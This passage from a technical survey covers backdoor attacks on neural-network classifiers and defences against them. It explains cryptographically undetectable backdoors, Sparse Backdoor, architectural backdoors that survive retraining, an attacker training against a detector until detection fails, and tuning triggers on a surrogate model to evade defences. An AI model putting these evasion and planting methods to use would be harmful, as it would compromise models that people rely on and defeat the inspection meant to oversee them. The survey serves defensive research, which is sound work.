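Knowing the attack family means assuming that the trigger takes a certain form. A defender with good reason to expect only 3-by-3 patches can ignore hats as triggers, but cannot rule out a natural 3-by-3 patch.

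### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They define a feature as any function that returns 1 for images with some property, such as cat ears, and 0 for all others. To measure its strength, they train many models on random subsets of the data. They then test the models on examples that have the feature, using only models that did not train on the example in question. Let g(k) be the average result when exactly k of the training examples had the feature. The feature's strength is

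s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

which is the gain from one more example. The "result" is the classification margin, roughly how far the labelled class is ahead of the others.

Suppose the margin on images with a red square rises from −3 to 5 as the number of training images with the square goes from 0 to 20, an average gain of 0.4 per image. If the margin on images with sky rises from 4 to 4.2 over the same range, the average gain is 0.01, so the square is a much stronger feature.

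The assumption follows from the attacker's goal. A backdoor works only if a fairly small number of poisoned examples changes the model's behaviour a great deal, and strength measures this effect. If some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's, and a defender would have no reason to remove the attacker's trigger first.

With this assumption, the defender can recover a parameter that the data alone would not reveal, namely which examples the attacker poisoned. Khaddaj and colleagues derive an algorithm that flags the training examples containing the strongest feature, so that the defender can discard them and retrain. They prove a guarantee for this algorithm and report that an efficient approximation works against a range of standard attacks. The approximation is necessary because measuring a feature's strength directly takes so much compute. To estimate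 the strength of one red square on CIFAR-10, they trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data.

The defender doesn't need to know the trigger's size, position or pattern. But a clean dataset also has a strongest feature. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of a rare dog breed, which is a strong feature because one more photograph of it helps the model a lot. A defender who applied the method without other evidence of an attack might throw away every photograph of that breed.

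### Undetectability as a game

The recipient of a finished model faces a different obstacle. The weights may contain all the information needed to expose a backdoor, but extracting it could take longer than anyone can wait. Cryptographers make this idea precise with a game between a referee and an inspector:

1. The referee secretly tosses a coin, then produces a clean model if it lands heads and a backdoored one if it lands tails.
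2. The inspector examines the model with any efficient algorithm, which means one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.
3. The inspector guesses how the coin landed.

The inspector's advantage is

| 2 × Pr[ correct guess ] − 1 |.

An inspector's advantage is 0 for random guessing, 1 for an inspector who is always right, and 0.12 for one who is right 56 per cent of the time. It also equals the share of backdoored models that the inspector flags minus the share of clean models flagged. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient inspector's advantage shrinks towards zero as the problem grows.

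In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such backdoors exist for three types of model if certain widely used cryptographic assumptions hold. Their example is a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key, and anyone with the key can change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it.

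| Models covered | What the inspector may use | What must be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Queries and answers only | Forging a digital signature |
| Random Fourier features | Weights, training data and random numbers | Certain problems about lattices |
| Random networks with one hidden layer | The full description of the model | Sparse PCA, explained below |

An inspector limited to queries cannot find any input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original, and cannot make a new triggered input after seeing others. These backdoors can also survive further training by gradient descent. However, the guarantee does not cover an inspector who reads the weights.

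In the other two results, the inspector can read the weights, but the models are much simpler. A model with random Fourier features passes each input through a fixed set of random waves, and only the linear classifier on top is trained. The attacker runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with its random numbers, so the randomness is the only hidden parameter. A client could prevent the attack by supplying the random numbers and verifying the computation, but this works only if the client already knows how to train the model and needs nothing but computing power.

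If a backdoor is undetectable, a defender cannot efficiently find its trigger either. An inspector who could efficiently find an input change that works on the backdoored model but not on clean ones could tell them apart by trying it. The theorems also limit what any test of robustness can show. Even if a training method produces models that withstand every small change to an input, an attacker with an undetectable backdoor for that method can produce a model that fails on a slightly altered version of every input. No efficient test can tell this model from a robust one.

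### Random Fourier features in working code

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, tested whether the second of these constructions works in practice, using only standard Python libraries. Their backdoored model was right on 68.8 per cent of clean inputs, compared with 68.4 per cent for a clean model. The secret change altered the backdoored model's answer 86.9 per cent of the time, while a random change did so 48.9 per cent of the time, which is about chance for two classes. After they corrected a parameter setting, the secret change altered the answer between 99.8 and 99.9 per cent of the time.

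They then ran six statistical tests, three on the weights and three on the models' behaviour, and found no significant difference from a clean model in any of them. They repeated one test of each kind at ten settings, with up to 128 input values, and again found none.

This is weak evidence of undetectability, because an inspector who knows the attack could do better than general tests of whether weights look random. In one setting, the secret change touched only five of 64 input values, and an inspector might be able to search all of the about 7.6 million ways to choose those five. Collins and colleagues warn that they chose these sizes for convenience and that the sizes have no cryptographic meaning.

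They did not test the proof that links detection to lattice problems, and no experiment of this kind could establish that those problems are hard. They also did not test inspectors who choose each query based on earlier answers, further training of the backdoored model, or smoothing of its inputs. They do point out a practical weakness in the attack. The attacker adds the same secret change to every input, so a defender who logs inputs might notice it recurring, even if inspecting the model itself reveals nothing.

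### Pre-trained image classifiers

Most people download deep networks rather than models with random features. In May 2026, Choudhary and colleagues extended the theory to pre-trained image classifiers with an attack called Sparse Backdoor. The inspector in their analysis sees every weight and knows the attack algorithm but not the attacker's secret choices. This is almost exactly the position of a family-aware defender.

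The proof rests on the hardness of sparse PCA, a problem about finding a faint pattern in noise. Someone receives t lists of d random numbers each and has to decide between two explanations:

- the numbers are pure noise, with distribution N(0, I);
- the lists vary more along one hidden direction v, with distribution N(0, I + θvvᵀ), where v involves only k of the d positions and k is at most about √d.

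With d = 10,000 and k = 100, there are more than 10^240 ways to choose the positions. Researchers believe no efficient algorithm can do much better than guess when θ is small enough. One reason is that an algorithm that could do so would also solve the planted clique problem, which is to tell whether someone has hidden a small group of fully connected points in a random network.

Choudhary and colleagues prove that if sparse PCA is hard in this range, every efficient inspector's advantage tends to zero as the network's layers get wider. The theorem gives no rate, so a defender cannot use it to bound the advantage for a network of a given width.

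### The noise-perturbed reference model

The game requires clean models for comparison, and it isn't obvious what those should be for pre-trained networks. Random features have a known distribution, but a pre-trained network is a single set of weights from a long training run. Choudhary and colleagues therefore build their own reference by adding random noise to some of the clean network's weights. The backdoored network gets the same kind of noise plus the backdoor.

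They argue that the reference must count as clean. If the noise is small compared with the gap between the network's first and second choices, the reference and the original agree on nearly all inputs. In their tests, the two agreed on 97 to almost 100 per cent of images. Any detector that classifies models by their behaviour should therefore classify both the same way. So a detector that can't tell the backdoored network from the reference either misses backdoors or flags clean models.

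But a repository that accepts models from strangers could refuse every model whose weights carry unusual noise, including the reference. Refusing the reference counts as a false alarm in the game, but it does little harm if honest suppliers never add such noise. The theorem doesn't rule out such a test, because it doesn't compare the backdoored network with normally trained networks.

The experiments used three networks (a small convolutional network, the larger ResNet-18, and a vision transformer) on three image datasets. The table gives percentages averaged over ten runs. The last column shows results after the defender fine-tuned the final layers for 20 passes over a set of clean images 1 per cent the size of the training set.

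| Images and network | Clean accuracy, reference | Clean accuracy, backdoored | Attack success rate | Attack success rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 80.0 | 74.1 | 99.5 | Over 99 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 | 40.3 |
| CIFAR-10, transformer | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 | Over 99 |
| House numbers, convolutional | 90.9 | 85.2 | 75.5 | 71.1 |
| House numbers, ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 | 3.1 |
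| House numbers, transformer | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 88.6 | 80.8 | 75.0 | 4.9 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 | 21.9 |
| Traffic signs, transformer | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 | 56.2 |

For some of these networks, an inspector could identify most of the backdoored versions just by measuring accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 references averaged 86.8 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the backdoored versions averaged 78.3 with a standard deviation of 4.3. If both sets of results roughly follow a bell curve, flagging everything below 85 per cent would catch about 94 per cent of the backdoored networks and almost none of the references. The theorem concerns the limit of very wide layers, so this result doesn't contradict it, but it suggests that the guarantee is weak at these sizes. The transformers lost much less accuracy, so the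 same test would be far less useful on them.

Choudhary and colleagues tried three trigger-inversion methods instead. Besides Neural Cleanse, they used FeatureRE, which searches the network's internal features, and UNICORN, which searches both the features and the image. The first two columns below show the published rates averaged over the nine combinations of images and network.

| Method | Backdoored networks flagged (per cent) | References flagged (per cent) | Mean advantage |
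|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 33 | 34 | 0.14 |
| FeatureRE | 32 | 31 | 0.01 |
| UNICORN | 31 | 17 | 0.21 |

The overall mean advantage was 0.12, which slightly overstates the detectors' performance. The formula ignores which kind of network was flagged more often, so Neural Cleanse scores 0.14 even though it flagged reference networks slightly more often than backdoored ones. With ten networks of each kind per combination, a detector that flagged 30 per cent of them at random would average about 0.16. UNICORN may have done better than chance, since its advantage reached 0.5 in two combinations, but ten pairs of networks are too few to be sure.

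The attack applies only to classifiers that end in fully connected layers, and Choudhary and colleagues tested it only on images. The theorem also doesn't cover defences that operate during training.

### When the defender holds the suspicious input

An inspector who examines a model in advance has to consider every possible input. A defender who waits until the model is in use has an easier job, because the attacker must eventually submit a triggered input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when such a defender can recognise it. They describe another game, for classifiers with two possible answers:

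1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from some class of functions F.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give a different answer from f at x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

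The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a method that wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

The trigger x* is drawn after the attacker has committed to the original function f, so the attacker can't choose it. Without this rule, the defender could not detect the backdoor. Suppose every function returns 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew x* in advance could choose an original that returns 1 at x* and a backdoored function that returns 1 at some other input. The defender would see the same kind of function in both cases and could not tell whether it was the original.

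With unlimited computing power, the result depends on the VC dimension of F. This is the largest number of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way, so it measures how flexible the class is. For straight lines that divide a plane in two, it is 3. If the VC dimension is d, Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best possible confidence is

max( 1/2, 1 − Θ(dε) ),

where Θ(dε) means dε up to a constant factor. The defender can be nearly certain when ε is much smaller than 1/d, and can do no better than a coin toss when ε is too large.

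The winning method resembles Deep Partition Aggregation. The defender draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and uses them to predict the answer at the suspicious input. With so few examples, the chance that any of them is among the altered inputs is at most about one in five. The defender repeats this many times with fresh inputs and rejects the suspicious input if most predictions disagree with the suspect function's answer.

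Setting ε = 1/10,000 allows about 2,000 examples per prediction. The defender's error is then at most about 3d/2,000 by the bounds in the proof, or 1.5 per cent if d = 10. If d = 1,000, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. A more flexible class gives the attacker more room to change one answer without changing the others.

### The same game with limited computing power

The method above can take exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also ask what an efficient defender can do. If an efficient algorithm can learn the functions in F from examples, an efficient defender can use that algorithm to make the predictions. They prove that the converse fails when every program has access to a shared random function, by constructing a class that is easy to defend but that no efficient algorithm can learn. They conjecture that such a class also exists without the shared random function.

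Defending a decision tree can take much less computation than learning one. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, with an answer at the end of each path. If all inputs are equally likely, a fraction 2^−j of them follows any given path with j questions. The defender counts the questions on the suspicious input's path and rejects the input if there are too many.

Suppose the attacker may change one answer in a million, and the original tree has 50 paths. Let the trigger follow a path of j questions in the original tree and one of j* questions in the backdoored tree. The two trees then disagree on every input that follows both paths, which is at least a 2^−(j + j*) share of all inputs. To keep this share below one in a million, j + j* must be at least 20, so one of the two paths has at least ten questions. The long path is probably not the one in the original tree,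 because a random input follows a path that long there with probability at most 50/1,024, or about 5 per cent. A defender who rejects inputs whose paths have ten or more questions is therefore wrong at most about 5 per cent of the time, and needs no training examples to do this.

An efficient defender has no such method for general programs. Christiano and colleagues consider all circuits of polynomial size, which can represent any program that runs in a fixed, reasonable amount of time. If one-way functions and a strong form of program scrambling called indistinguishability obfuscation exist, an efficient defender can do hardly better than guess whether a given input is the trigger, even if the attacker changes the answer on just that one input. The obstacle is purely computational, since a defender with unlimited time would almost always succeed. An efficient defender cannot work out what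 the original function would have answered, and so cannot reliably tell whether the answer has been changed.

Neural networks fall somewhere between small decision trees and arbitrary circuits, and nobody has shown exactly where. The game is also an imperfect model of patch attacks, because it draws the trigger from the ordinary distribution of inputs, where a photograph with the attacker's patch would almost never occur.

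### Removing a backdoor by asking other questions

A defender who needs only a trustworthy answer may be able to get one without deciding whether the model or the input is suspicious. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) develops this approach from an older technique for correcting faulty programs. The defender works out the answer for the suspicious input x from the model's outputs on random inputs, without running the model on x itself.

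The simplest case is a linear task in modular arithmetic. The input x is a pair of whole numbers (a, b), each from 0 to 96, and the correct answer L(a, b) is the remainder when 3a + 5b is divided by 97. For x = (10, 20), 3a + 5b is 130, so the correct answer is 33. The attacker has supplied a model f that answers 0 for this input.

The defender picks a random input r, say (40, 7), and adds it to x to get (50, 27). The model's answers to these two inputs are 58 and 91, both correct. The defender subtracts:

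f(x + r) − f(r) = 91 − 58 = 33.

This is the right answer for x, although the model gets x wrong when given it directly. The method works because L is linear, so L(x + r) − L(r) = L(x) for every r. The subtraction is also modulo 97.

Suppose the model is wrong on 5 per cent of all inputs, and the attacker chooses which ones. Both r and x + r are equally likely to be any input, so each query has a 5 per cent chance of a wrong answer, and the subtraction is wrong at most 10 per cent of the time. The defender repeats the procedure with fresh values of r and takes the majority answer. After 15 repetitions, or 30 queries, the probability that most results are wrong is at most about 1 in 30,000. This holds even if the attacker knows the method and chooses x, because the attacker can't predict r.

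The defender does not need to know the trigger, the target label or the attacker's random choices. The model only has to be right on most ordinary inputs, which the defender can check with a modest number of labelled examples.

### Why the true labels need structure

The defence depends on a rule that connects the correct answer for x with the correct answers for other inputs. If the task were not linear, subtraction would give the wrong result even with a perfect model. Nobody knows a suitable rule for photographs. Adding a random image to a picture of a cat produces noise, and the label "lorry" cannot be meaningfully subtracted from the label "dog".

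This assumption is about the task, not the model. In this setting, the attacker controls the model but not the true labels, so they can't violate the assumption. By contrast, smoothing a finished model requires the model to behave well near x. An attacker targeting x can corrupt the whole neighbourhood around it, which is such a small part of the input space that ordinary accuracy hardly changes. Queries spread over the whole space almost always miss the corrupted region.

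Real-valued inputs make the method harder to apply. If each input value must lie between 0 and 1, adding 0.5 to 0.9 gives 1.4, which is outside the range. Even when the sum stays inside, its distribution depends on x, so an attacker might arrange for it to land on inputs the model gets wrong. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* solves this problem by choosing two points on a straight line through x so that each point, taken alone, is equally likely to be anywhere in the permitted region. The defender draws a line through the model's two answers, reads off the value at x, repeats this many times, and takes the median.

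Extending a line magnifies small errors. If the input has n values and the defender wants an answer within δ of the right one, the model's error must be at most δ/(20n) on most inputs. With n = 100, that is δ/2,000. The attacker can still move the answer anywhere within δ of the right one.

The other results also trade accuracy for savings in data or computation. Here s is the number of repetitions, up to a constant factor.

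| True labels are close to | Accuracy the model needs on most or all inputs | Cost of removal | Cost of learning afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linear function of n values | Within δ/(20n) on most | About s queries, no labelled examples | At least about n labelled examples |
| A polynomial of degree d | Within δ/O(nd²)^d on most | About ds queries, no labelled examples | About n^d labelled examples or more |
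| A Fourier-heavy function | Average squared error of order τ² over all | Queries and some labelled examples | Depends on the function |

The polynomial case quickly becomes demanding. For n = 100 and d = 2, the factor (nd²)^d is already 160,000, before any constant.

For linear tasks, the defender can improve the result if the true labels contain only random, well-behaved noise. The defender can compare the model's answers with some correctly labelled examples, estimate the bias the attacker introduced, and subtract it. The errors then grow by a factor of about n^0.9 instead of n, and the attacker can no longer shift the average answer for any input.

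The last row of the table concerns functions of yes-or-no inputs. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity records whether an even or odd number of certain inputs are "yes". A function is τ-heavy if every nonzero weight has size at least τ. If the suspect model is close enough to the true function, these weights can still be detected in it, whatever else the attacker did. The defender uses queries to list the parities with large weights, then estimates the weights from fresh labelled data. This gives a complete new model that is practically independent of the attacker's choices. For decision trees of depth log n, this takes polynomial time, while the fastest known method for learning them from random examples takes about n^(log n) steps.

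All of these guarantees define security the same way, by requiring the defender's output to be essentially the same as that of a clean model, or distribution of models, defined without reference to the suspect one. The output can still be wrong on some inputs, since a clean model makes mistakes too. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* shows that no method can meet this standard for every distribution of data, so the defender has to know something about the task.

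### Why failed detection does not mean failed removal

An inspector has to find out whether a model is backdoored, while a defender who removes backdoors only needs an output that doesn't depend on whether it is. In the linear example, the defender gets 33 from both the clean model and the backdoored one, and so can't tell which model produced it. Summing event recordings over time likewise erases a swap of frames without revealing it.

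A defender who has a corrected answer to x can compare it with the model's answer. A disagreement may reveal an attack as it happens, but it doesn't prove one, because a model that is wrong on 5 per cent of ordinary inputs will disagree fairly often anyway. The comparison also doesn't help an inspector find the backdoor in advance, because the inspector would first have to find an input on which the backdoor makes the two answers differ.

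Some undetectable backdoors cannot be removed. The result on circuits rules out any efficient general method for recovering the original function's answer, because comparing that answer with the suspect function's would reveal the trigger. Removal has to exploit something specific, such as the task being linear or the trigger changing the input in a known way.

Without such a guarantee, a defender who can't detect a backdoor also can't confirm that it is gone. Fine-tuning cut the success rate of Sparse Backdoor from 80.4 to 3.1 per cent in one network, but the defender would need the trigger to measure that. Clean accuracy is a poor substitute. In the convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a single pass of fine-tuning raised clean accuracy from 74.1 to 79.1 per cent, close to the original 80.2, but the attack still worked more than 99 per cent of the time.

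## Attackers who know the defence

Most attackers in the experiments so far chose their trigger without knowing what the defender would do. A family-aware defender makes four assumptions that an attacker who knows the defence can break.

| What the attacker does | Assumption that fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds the budget | The trigger's size or the number of poisoned examples stays below a limit | 500 poisoned images against a vote certified for nine |
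| Picks parameters that survive | The defence works for every trigger in the family | A smooth trigger against a blur |
| Combines families | The attacker makes only one kind of change | A patch that also moves over time |
| Leaves the family | The backdoor has the expected form and sits in the expected place | A backdoor in the network's structure |

### Larger budgets and surviving parameters

Exceeding the budget voids a certificate, but a larger trigger is easier to see and a larger number of poisoned examples is easier to find. Abad and colleagues measured how the poisoning rate affects defences that have no certificate. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), averaged over several attacks and networks.

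| Defence | 0.5% poisoned | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 41 | 64 | 80 | 95 |
| Metasift, which picks out a clean subset of the data | 8 | 23 | 48 | 68 |
| PDB, which plants a backdoor of the defender's own | 34 | 37 | 22 | 21 |
| Trap and Replace, which lures the backdoor into layers that the defender then replaces | 27 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

Some of the rise in the first two rows would happen without any defence, because models learn a trigger better from more examples. The mix of attacks also varies with the poisoning rate. Still, poisoning more data did not help the attacker against PDB or Trap and Replace. A defence that isolates the poisoned data may need a minimum amount of it, so an attacker might do better by using less.

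An attacker who stays within the budget can search the family for a trigger that the defence misses. Suppose a filter stops 95 per cent of the patches in a family. An attacker who picks one patch at random will probably fail, but an attacker who can test random patches on a private copy of the filter will find one that gets through after about 20 tries on average.

### Combining two families

Two defences that each work alone can fail against a combined attack. For example, suppose the defender of a video classifier averages all the frames, which erases changes in their order, and applies a 3-by-3 median filter, which erases small patches. The attacker uses a bright 2-by-2 patch that moves one pixel to the right in every frame.

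If the defender applies the median filter to each frame before averaging, the patch disappears, because it fills at most four of the nine values in any window. Averaging first turns the moving patch into a faint streak two pixels high, which the filter keeps because a window on the streak contains six values from it. Both versions of the defence would pass separate tests on still patches and reordered frames, and only a test on the combination would distinguish them.

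An attacker can also design a backdoor that activates only when two changes are present at once. A defender who knows the patch's colours needs 915 trials to search separately through the 900 patch positions and 15 wrap-around shifts counted earlier, but 13,500 to search every combination of the two.

### Backdoors in the network's structure

The retraining defences described so far look for a backdoor in the training data or the weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) shows that an attacker can instead put one in the architecture, meaning which layers a network has and how they connect.

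The backdoored network has an extra path from the input image to a late layer. A fixed calculation on this path produces almost nothing for ordinary images, but when the trigger is present it produces a value large enough to swamp the network's normal activity. The path has no trainable weights. An attacker could publish such a network as open-source code, and people who copied the code would train the backdoored network themselves.

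Bober-Irizar and colleagues compared this attack with two that work through the weights. BadNets, by Gu and colleagues, poisons the training data, and Handcrafted edits the weights of a trained network directly. The attacker trained each network on CIFAR-10, and all three attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. The defender then discarded the weights and trained the same architectures from scratch on photographs of 12 celebrities. The researchers trained each model 50 times.

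After retraining, the trigger affected the BadNets and Handcrafted networks no more than a network that never had a backdoor. In the network with the architectural backdoor, the trigger cut accuracy to about an eighth, no better than random guessing. In the examples shown, this network identified every face with the trigger as Will Smith. Its accuracy on clean photographs was modestly lower than normal.

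The BadNets and Handcrafted backdoors could not survive this experiment, because the defender discarded the weights that held them. In a fairer test, the defender took a network trained on German traffic signs and fine-tuned it on Belgian ones. The Handcrafted backdoor vanished after one pass over the data and the BadNets backdoor faded slowly, but the architectural backdoor remained.

Voting would not help here, because the backdoor is in the architecture. If a defender trains 50 models with this architecture on separate parts of the data, all 50 contain the backdoor. The vote certificate would still be correct, because no poisoned example changed the answer. But erasing the trigger from the input could still work, since the trigger in these experiments was a 3-by-3 checkerboard, an ordinary member of the patch family.

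The attacker can cause errors but can't choose which wrong answer the model gives, because the extra path affects all the outputs alike. Bober-Irizar and colleagues searched automatically for backdoored architectures, but the backdoors they found were weak, and fine-tuning nearly always removed them within a few passes. They suggest rejecting any architecture with a direct path from input to output, and checking for components whose output rarely varies. A trainer who takes the architecture from a trusted source avoids this version of the attack.

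Later attacks are harder to spot. Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, survey the defences and conclude that practical ones that work at scale are still lacking. They describe several approaches:

- Comparing the finished network with its intended design is cheap and finds obvious extra branches. It can miss a backdoor spread over several layers.
- Searching for inputs that activate the backdoor can confirm an attack, but struggles when the trigger has several conditions.
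- Formal verification can prove that no small change to given inputs activates a hidden branch, but it is too slow for large networks.
- Cutting out a suspicious branch works if the branch is separate from the rest. If it shares layers with normal processing, removing it may harm accuracy.

Even a trusted design may not be enough, because the software that converts a network to run on particular hardware can insert a branch. A defender therefore has to check the source code and, after each conversion, the converted network.

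Some of the survey's evidence is weaker than it looks. Childress and colleagues credit Bober-Irizar and colleagues with cutting the attack success rate from 100 to 2 per cent by removing the branch, but the 2022 preprint contains no such experiment. Childress and colleagues also report that a commercial scanner flagged suspicious structures in public models, but acknowledge that nobody has publicly shown that these structures work as backdoors.

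### A game between attacker and detector

If an attacker adapts to a detector, the defender can retrain it, and the attacker can adapt again. *POSTER* (Sahabandu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a three-page account of work in progress, analyses this contest as a game.

The detector sees only a model's outputs on random inputs. It gives each output a score h between 0 and 1, where a high score means that the model looks clean. Let z_C be an output from a clean model and z_T one from a backdoored model. The defender trains the detector to maximise

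E[ log h(z_C) ] + E[ log(1 − h(z_T)) ].

The attacker then retrains the backdoored model to minimise

E[ log(1 − h(z_T)) ] + loss on triggered inputs + loss on clean inputs.

The first term of the attacker's loss is low when the detector classifies the backdoored model as clean. The other two terms keep the backdoor working and the clean accuracy high. The attacker can train their own copy of the detector against the backdoored model, stopping when neither improves.

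Suppose an output has a probability of 0.03 under clean models and 0.01 under backdoored ones. The detector's best score for it is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01), or 0.75. If the attacker makes the two probabilities equal, the best score is 0.5, and the defender can't use that output to distinguish clean models from backdoored ones. Sahabandu and colleagues state that at the game's optimal solution, clean and backdoored models have identical output distributions on random inputs, so the attacker escapes detection.

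This conclusion assumes that the attacker controls the model's training and can imitate the detector. It also assumes that the network has enough spare capacity to serve all three of the attacker's aims at once, and that both sides reach the optimum, which taking turns to optimise does not guarantee. The poster gives no proof, and the result doesn't cover a detector that reads the weights.

In preliminary experiments, the attacker evaded four detectors, including Neural Cleanse, STRIP and the detector by Xu and colleagues. The area under the ROC curve was 0 on three image datasets and close to 0 on speech. If the detector could not tell backdoored models from clean ones, the area would be 0.5. At 0, it scores every backdoored model as cleaner than every clean one, so a defender could separate the two perfectly by reversing the scores. The attacker seems to have overcorrected against a detector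 that stayed fixed.

Sahabandu and colleagues say detection also got significantly worse when the defender moved last, but they give no figures for this. Their evidence is therefore stronger against fixed detectors than against retrained ones. Twenty rounds of the game took 46 to 78 hours of training, depending on the dataset, which a determined attacker could easily manage.

The game says little about removal, because nothing in the attacker's objective makes the backdoor hard to remove. An attacker who expects the defender to treat every model, suspicious or not, has to solve a different problem:

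max over w of { attack success rate of R(f_w) }, while R(f_w) stays accurate on clean inputs,

where R is the defender's treatment. If R is fine-tuning, the attacker may find weights that survive it, as Sparse Backdoor did in several networks. If R sums every recording over time, a trigger that only moves events fails whatever the weights.

Evading detection can still prevent removal if the defender tries to remove backdoors only from models that a detector flags.

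### Triggers tuned on a surrogate model

Many papers include a test against an attacker who knows the defence, but some of these tests are easy to pass. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (August 2026) is an example. The trainer adds a small decoy branch alongside the main network. Triggers are usually simpler to learn than real objects, so the decoy tends to learn the backdoor first. Training then pushes the two branches towards different answers, and the trainer discards the decoy at the end.

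The researchers tested three attackers who know about the decoy. Each knows the network's architecture and has all the clean data, but can't interfere with training after handing over the poisoned data. Each attacker trains a surrogate, a stand-in for the victim's model, and uses it to tune a faint change to each poisoned image. The change can shift each pixel value by at most 8 of its 256 levels. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

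| What the attacker tries to do | Surrogate model | New model trained with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Make poisoned images slow to learn | 99.99 | 0 |
| Stop the decoy from learning them | 99.84 | 0.01 |
| Make the network process them like clean images | 80.84 | 1.90 |

The columns differ in both the use of the defence and the random weights from which training starts. The attacker tuned the changes while training one particular surrogate, so a model trained from new weights may not respond to them even without a defence. The researchers attribute the results mainly to the triggers' poor transfer to a newly trained model.

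To separate the two effects, they would need to train a new model on the same poisoned images without the defence, and they report no such control. If the attack worked only 5 per cent of the time on that model, the defence would have reduced its success rate from 5 per cent to 0, not from 99.99 per cent. There is some sign that the defence mattered in the second test, because the decoy still absorbed the poisoned images early in the new training.

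Either way, the failure of these attacks is weak evidence of how well the best possible attack would do. A stronger attacker would look for poisoned data that works on average across many models newly trained with the defence in place. Testing each candidate would take at least one full training run. On the smaller of the two networks, training with the decoy takes about 22 minutes, so 1,000 candidates would take about 15 days on one graphics card. That much computation is a good reason for researchers to use a surrogate, but it would not stop a patient attacker.

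Another experiment from the same paper suggests that the defence may be fragile. A decoy with two blocks of layers, the standard size for this network, cut the success rate of a warping attack to 1.3 per cent, but with one block or three, the rate was 80 per cent or more. Simple patch attacks failed against all three sizes. The researchers give a rule for choosing the size and suggest adjusting the decoy for new attacks, but a trainer who doesn't know the attack can't tell what adjustment to make. An attacker who knows the decoy's size might succeed just by choosing a trigger that a decoy of that size is bad at catching.

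### Tests that measure the wrong failure

A test can also mislead if it assumes the wrong objective for the attacker. *TIMEGUARD* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defends models that forecast several related quantities, such as traffic at different places. The attacker can alter the training data at chosen times and for chosen quantities, but doesn't control the training. The attacker inserts a trigger followed by a chosen pattern, so that the model learns to forecast this pattern whenever the trigger appears, but also wants forecasts to stay accurate otherwise.

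TimeGuard first trains on the data that looks most reliable, assessing each quantity separately, and adds more data as training continues. The table shows average errors on traffic data. A good defence has a low error on clean inputs and a high distance from the attacker's pattern.

| Defence | Error on clean inputs | Distance from attacker's pattern, fixed random trigger | Distance from attacker's pattern, BackTime |
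|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 17.8 | 14.2 |
| PDB | 18.6–19.0 | 54.7 | 22.4 |
| TimeGuard | 17.9–18.0 | 104.7 | 39.3 |

BackTime uses a neural network to design a trigger for each part of the data. It is a strong attack, but its attacker aims for a particular forecast and does not try to evade TimeGuard. These attackers also poison only 30 per cent of the quantities. TimeGuard assumes that most quantities are clean, and an attacker who altered the majority would violate that assumption.

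A forecast can be far from the attacker's pattern and still be wrong. Suppose the true traffic flow is 200 vehicles, the attacker wants a forecast of 100, and the model forecasts 400. The forecast is 300 away from the attacker's pattern, which makes the defence look excellent, but it is also 200 away from the true value. That error would satisfy an attacker who only wanted to cause disruption. To test a defence against such an attacker, researchers also need to measure how far triggered forecasts are from the true values.

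### What 183 defence papers tested

Nearly all the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed come from leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025. About 58 per cent included an attacker who adapts to the defence. The share was higher at security conferences (67 per cent) than at AI conferences (55 per cent). The decoy tests show that including such an attacker doesn't guarantee a demanding test.

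Over 73 per cent of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which are easy datasets, and only about 20 per cent on the full ImageNet task. The five most common attacks all date from 2021 or earlier. Only about 5 per cent of the papers reported how long their defence takes to run.

The reviewers then ran over 3,000 experiments of their own on 16 defences, and 2,798 of these runs finished successfully. They used MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, four types of network and five standard attacks, and kept each defence's default settings.

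No defence did well on all three datasets. PDB was among the best on MNIST, with clean accuracy of about 99 per cent and attack success rates below 10 per cent, but it failed completely on ImageNet. Metasift was the only defence that worked on ImageNet, where it kept clean accuracy between 66 and 80 per cent and attack success at 1 per cent or less. The others either failed to stop the attacks there or made the model unusable. On CIFAR-100, however, Metasift's average clean accuracy was only about 12 per cent.

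The reviewers acknowledge that tuning each defence for each dataset would probably have improved these results. But a defender who doesn't know the attack can't measure its success rate to tune against it. The experiments also favoured the defences in one respect, because none of the five attacks was designed to defeat a particular defence.

When the reviewers repeated one experiment ten times, the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences, so a single good result may depend heavily on the random seed.

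### A test procedure for a family-aware defence

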